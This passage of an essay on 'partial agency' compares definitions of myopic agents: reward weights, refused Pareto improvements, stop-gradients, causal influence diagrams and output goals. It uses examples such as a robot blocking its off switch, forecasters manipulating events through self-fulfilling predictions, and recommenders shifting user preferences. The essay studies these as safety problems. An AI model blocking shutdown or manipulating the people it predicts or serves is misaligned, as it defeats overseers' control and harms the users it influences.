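An experimenter can find how far into the future an agent's concern extends by offering it a benefit that arrives after its episode ends. But in several of the eight cases, the system ignores a channel within a single step, so a definition of partial agency can't refer only to time.

Demski never settled on a definition. He said he chose the term "partial agency" partly so that nobody would mistake it for something better defined. When a reader complained that he hadn't said what he meant by myopia, he answered that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty.

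### Weights on rewards

His most precise proposal uses the weights fₙ(i) that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. He called a full set of these weights a generalized objective. He counts an agent as myopic if its weights cannot be written as a function of i alone.

- Absolute myopia: fₙ(i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise.
- Steady discounting: fₙ(i) = cⁱ⁻ⁿ for i ≥ n, where c is between 0 and 1, and 0 for earlier rewards.
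- The robot that put off its pruning: fₙ(i) = 1 if i = n, and ½ for every later reward.

All three formulas contain n, so steady discounting seems to fail the test along with the others. But suppose c is ½. On Monday the agent gives Tuesday's coin a weight of ½ and Wednesday's a weight of ¼. On Tuesday the weights are 1 and ½. On both days Tuesday's coin counts twice as much as Wednesday's, so the agent makes the same choices between them. Multiplying each decision's weights by cⁿ leaves those choices unchanged and turns the formula into cⁱ, which doesn't contain n. (The new weights also count rewards from before the decision, but this makes no difference if the decision can't affect them.)

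The pruning robot can't pass in this way, because on Monday it counts Tuesday's and Wednesday's coins equally, but on Tuesday it counts Tuesday's coins twice as much as Wednesday's. Absolute myopia fails too, because Tuesday's reward has a weight of 0 in Monday's decision and 1 in Tuesday's, and no rescaling turns 0 into 1.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that, in general, an agent's decisions agree over time only if its weights on the remaining rewards stay the same up to scaling. If the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, only steady discounting qualifies. Rounding errors in such weights can't seriously affect the agent's behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an agent's return in the same form, weighting each reward by its position alone and normalizing the total.

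The test therefore detects disagreement between an agent's decisions, not a short horizon. An agent with c = 0.001 passes, even though it wouldn't give up one coin today for 999 tomorrow. An agent with c = 0 behaves almost identically but fails.

Demski also had to assume that an agent makes each decision taking its other decisions as given. If the pruning robot could coordinate its decisions across the seven mornings, it would prune on all of them and act like an agent with a single set of weights. He therefore excluded decision theories that would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

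The test does not detect self-fulfilling forecasts. In the earlier example, the honest forecast of 0.5 had an expected score of −0.25, and announcing 0 raised it to −0.20. The whole gain is in the present score, to which even an absolutely myopic agent gives a weight of 1. An honest forecaster and a manipulative one can have the same weights, because they differ in how they treat the event, not in which scores they count. The test misses the causal agent in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason, since its earlier and later decisions conflict even though its weights on money stay the same.

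### Refusing improvements

Demski proposes more broadly that a myopic agent refuses some Pareto improvements, which are changes that help some of its decision points and harm none. An agent that took all of them would behave as if it had a single set of weights. The proposal covers both the honest forecaster, which could have scored −0.20 without harming any other decision, and the causal agent, which would have been richer with a policy of taking one box.

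He found the definition unsatisfying because it only lists the improvements an agent refuses, whereas the weights describe what a myopic agent is trying to do. The definition also has to account for learning, since an agent can't take an improvement before it has worked out its situation.

Another weakness of this definition is that it counts the bus company's honest forecaster, which never manipulates, as partial only if Monday's decision gives Tuesday's loss a weight of at least 0.2. Making Monday's forecast too high adds 0.1 to Monday's loss and takes 0.5 off Tuesday's. If each day's decision counts only that day's loss, this is not a Pareto improvement, because Monday is worse off. Manipulating every day isn't one either, because the first day's loss still rises by 0.1 and no earlier manipulation offsets it. So the honest forecaster refuses no Pareto improvement. An agent that discounted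 steadily with c = 0.1 would make the same forecasts, since it would count Tuesday's gain as only 0.05.

### Holding something fixed

The stop-gradient form doesn't need separate decision points. A system's payoff is R(x, y(x)), where y depends on the system's choice x, but the system improves x as if y were fixed. A commenter, Tetraspace Grouping, tried to make this exact. At each step, the system picks the small change δx that most increases R(x₀ + δx, y(x₀)), but the payoff it gets is R(x₀ + δx, y(x₀ + δx)). Tetraspace Grouping called this myopia and used "stop-gradient" for the reverse, in which the system expects y to respond but y doesn't change. A stallholder who brought six crates to make a rival cut back, and whose rival never noticed, would be an example of the reverse.

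The attempt also connects this form to the weights. Suppose the system gives reward j a weight of fⱼ and takes a step of size ε in the direction that increases the weighted total. The unweighted total then changes by

ε (Σ ∂rᵢ/∂x)(Σ fⱼ ∂rⱼ/∂x),

which is negative if the two sums have opposite signs. In the bus example, a stronger push on Monday's forecast changes Monday's reward by −0.1 and Tuesday's by +0.5. The first sum is 0.4. If only Monday counts, the second is −0.1, so each training step lowers the total by 0.04ε.

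Tetraspace Grouping also asked whether partial agency could be a kind of uncertainty. If a system expects the effects through y to cancel out on average, so that E[(∂R/∂y)(dy/dx)] = 0, it will ignore y even if it is trying to maximize everything. Suppose a stallholder thinks a rival is as likely to respond with an extra crate as with one fewer. He does best to treat the rival's crates as fixed, so he behaves like a partial agent without being one. To tell a partial agent from an uncertain full agent, someone would have to show him how the rival really responds and see whether he changes his order.

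### Drawing the paths

In *Partial Agency*, Demski asked whether a notion based on causal diagrams might describe partial agents better than time preference or stop-gradients. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities were developing such a notion.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which contain a node for the agent's decision, nodes for the things it may affect, and a node for its utility, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if changing X alone, in the way that some decision would change it, would alter the expected utility of every optimal policy. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility. When there is such a path, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the model's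 probabilities and utilities.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. One path runs from the posts directly to the clicks, and another runs through the user's opinions, so the system may earn more reward by making users more emotional and easier to predict. The designers can remove the second path by basing the reward on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system is then still rewarded for offering posts people like, but not for changing what they like.

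Diagrams also cover the self-fulfilling forecasts that the weights missed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. People read an answer and react to it, so the diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The paper shows how the counterfactual oracle, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, breaks this path. A biased coin is tossed for each answer. If it lands heads, people read the answer and the system gets zero reward whatever happens. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets a reward of 1 or −1 once the truth is known. The answer can therefore affect the world only when the system's reward doesn't depend on what happens.

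*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the diagram into a training method. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent maximizes only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate these effects, the designers give the delicate part the values it would have had after some default action.

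In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent trained on the new objective treats the person as still on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long path. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. It uses what it knows about the delicate part of the world but has no reason to change that part.

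Fixing a variable at a default can lead to different behaviour from fixing it at its latest value. Suppose the stallholder's default is six crates, to which the rival responds with three. If he treats the rival's number as fixed at three, he brings 4.5 crates every day and earns about 16.9 coins. The stallholder who treated the rival's latest number as fixed gradually dropped to four crates and earned 16 coins.

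As with most ways of making an agent ignore something, an agent trained with this method may still change the delicate part as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed those preferences somewhat. Designers can identify the path-specific effects from experiments alone only over a single step. Beyond that, they need a simulator or extra assumptions.

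Diagrams also have limits. They show whether a path exists but not how much weight the agent gives it, so they can't distinguish the pruning robot, which counts tomorrow's coins at half their value, from one that counts them in full. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the choice to the box because the predictor has already filled it, so the diagram leaves out the same connection that the causal agent does. A diagram of the training objective also needn't describe what a system learns. Some of the Q-learners in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues learned to cooperate, although their objective counted only immediate rewards.

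### Goals about outputs

Hubinger thought even absolute myopia was too weak for his purposes, because an absolutely myopic agent could still manipulate the world through self-fulfilling forecasts. He distinguished goals about the state of the world, the agent's experience and the agent's output. A goal about the world turns too easily into full agency. An agent with a goal about its experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself. He wanted an agent that cares only about its output and doesn't consider the output's effects.

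Demski objected that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. The parcel robot's expected work was 5 units if it worked normally and 8.1 if it blocked its off switch. Someone could assign those values directly to the outputs "work normally" and "block the switch", without mentioning parcels, and the robot would still block the switch. Hubinger agreed and said he meant a function of the output that doesn't depend on the output's consequences.

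Under that reply, his proposal requires a causal diagram in which an arrow runs directly from the output to the utility and no other path connects them. Another commenter pointed out that a goal about the contents of certain memory cells is a goal about the world, so "output" has to mean the output that the program defines mathematically.

MONA, the method in which an overseer approves each action, shows why the form of the goal isn't enough. The overseer who gives planting a tomato seed an approval of 9 has already estimated what the tomatoes will earn, so the approval reflects distant consequences. MONA does Demski's rewriting on purpose, and its safety comes from having the overseer make that estimate.

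Hubinger accepted that when several self-fulfilling forecasts would be correct, an output goal doesn't determine which one a system gives. He wasn't very concerned about this as long as nothing in the system was choosing among them deceptively.

### The definitions compared

The table takes one system from each case and asks whether each definition identifies what that system ignores.

| System and what it ignores | Weights | Refused improvements | Stop-gradient | Causal diagram | Output goal |
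|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus forecaster: the next day's question | Yes | No | Yes | If it shows the training objective | Yes |
| Honest forecaster: its effect on the event | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pruning robot: the gain from pruning every day | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Polluting gene: the harm to the population | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Causal agent: the predictor's response to its policy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
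| Myopic traveller: the towns | Yes | If the trains are equally comfortable | No | Yes | No |
| Neutral agent: how long it runs | No | If longer runs count as a gain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model trained on whole tasks: later tasks | Yes | No | Yes | If it shows the training objective | No |

The stop-gradient form fits seven of the eight cases. It does not fit the traveller who cares only about the next train ride, because nothing this traveller values depends on the towns. Its drawback is that whoever applies it has to decide what the payoff is and what the system is holding fixed. Designers who draw a causal diagram have to make both decisions explicitly, so diagrams are more useful for building a system, even though they fit fewer of the cases.

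The best definition combines the two and makes partial agency relative to a payoff and a channel. A system is partial if its choice can change the payoff through that channel but it chooses as though the choice had no effect there. A forecaster that announces 0 to raise today's score is a full agent with respect to today's score. If the announcement also makes tomorrow's event harder to predict, and the forecaster ignores this, it is a partial agent with respect to its total score.

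### An agent that ignores nothing

Rohin Shah describes an algorithm outside the universe that replays all of history until the agent in it is optimal. This defines full agency without listing any channels. The algorithm doesn't discount later events. If they matter less, the utility function should give them less weight.

The algorithm selects on the final result, which includes effects through channels nobody has thought of. For example, if someone in the simulated world can predict the agent, agents that take one box end up richer, and the algorithm keeps them.

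A learner inside the world can't match it, because the learner has to learn from pieces of a single history and misses effects that run from one piece to the next. Longer pieces miss fewer of these effects, but no learner can wait until history ends before using what it has learned.

Shah also pointed out that the world can be set up to defeat any particular learner. Suppose a machine contains a copy of the learner's program. Before each round, it predicts which of two buttons the learner will press and puts a coin under the other. A learner that doesn't choose at random never gets a coin, whatever it learns. An agent that always pressed the button the learner wouldn't press would get a coin every time, and the algorithm outside the universe could find that agent, because the machine has no copy of the algorithm. The learner can't do what that agent does, because it would have to press the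 button it doesn't press.

Even the outside algorithm needs a well-defined total to maximize, and without discounting there may not be one. Demski noted that average reward doesn't solve this within his framework. Average reward is the limit of steady discounting as c approaches 1, and if the weights always add up to 1, each weight shrinks to zero in that limit.

Every real system is a partial agent by Shah's standard. The standard helps identify what a given learner leaves out, but it can't distinguish the honest forecaster from the manipulative one, since both fall short of it.

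### Doubts about the concept

Shah preferred to divide the cases by means and ends. That division fits the greenhouse robot's critic well, since the robot needs the critic only for growing tomatoes. But it doesn't explain why training moves the critic's predictions toward the coins rather than the coins toward the predictions, and it applies even less well to the polluting gene, which has neither means nor ends.

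The forum post *managed vs unmanaged agency* suggests that the division between means and ends arises because a mind contains smaller agents, and those that the larger agent supervises closely look like its instruments. That would fit the critic, but it replaces one question about partial agency with another about how the larger agent keeps the smaller ones to their task.

The honest forecaster is a good reason to reject the idea that a partial agent is just a group of full agents in conflict. It makes one forecast, gets one score, and still passes up 0.05, though no other agent is competing with it. The only possible second player is the event itself, which isn't trying to get anything. Absolute myopia fits the idea better, because each step could be a separate agent that maximizes its own reward and doesn't care about the others. Even there, Demski used game theory to describe such weights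 but preferred to think of one learner acquiring one myopic policy.

Demski's concern that short horizons may be just a preference about time is harder to dismiss. By the relative definition, he was right about the traveller who cares only about the next ride. That traveller lacks nothing with respect to their own payoff, and is partial only with respect to somebody else's, which includes the towns. But the bad planner, who cared about the towns and misjudged the junction, was partial by their own standards. Both can make the same choice on the platform, so calling them both "myopic" obscures a difference that matters a great deal for what each will do after learning more.

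### Four sources of partial agency

The same behaviour can have several origins. Imagine four forecasters that each announce 0.5 when announcing 0 would have scored better.

The first is partial because of how it was trained. Gradient descent moved its forecasts toward what had happened and never reinforced them for changing the event. The bus forecaster is partial for the same reason, as is a model that ignores later tasks because it never received any reward from them. The polluting gene is similar, but it was shaped by natural selection instead of training.

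Another forecaster is honest because of its values. It wants its forecast to match the probability and doesn't care how predictable the event is, so it gains nothing by announcing 0. It resembles the traveller who doesn't care about the towns, and it counts as a partial agent only if we judge it by the score.

A third wants a high score but follows a decision rule, such as LCDT, that treats its announcement as having no effect on what other people decide. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem is also partial because of its decision rule.

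The last would manipulate the event if doing so raised its score, but its designers scored it so that manipulation gains nothing, for example with a counterfactual oracle. MONA and the neutral agent with an off switch are also partial by design, although their designers have to rely on training to implement the design.

We can't tell the four forecasters apart from their forecasts alone, but certain changes would affect them differently. An outer loop that kept the highest-scoring forecasters could replace the first with a manipulator. Evidence that customers react to forecasts would not change how the second behaves, and the third would have to give up its decision rule before it could act on that evidence. The fourth would start to manipulate as soon as someone restored the ordinary score.
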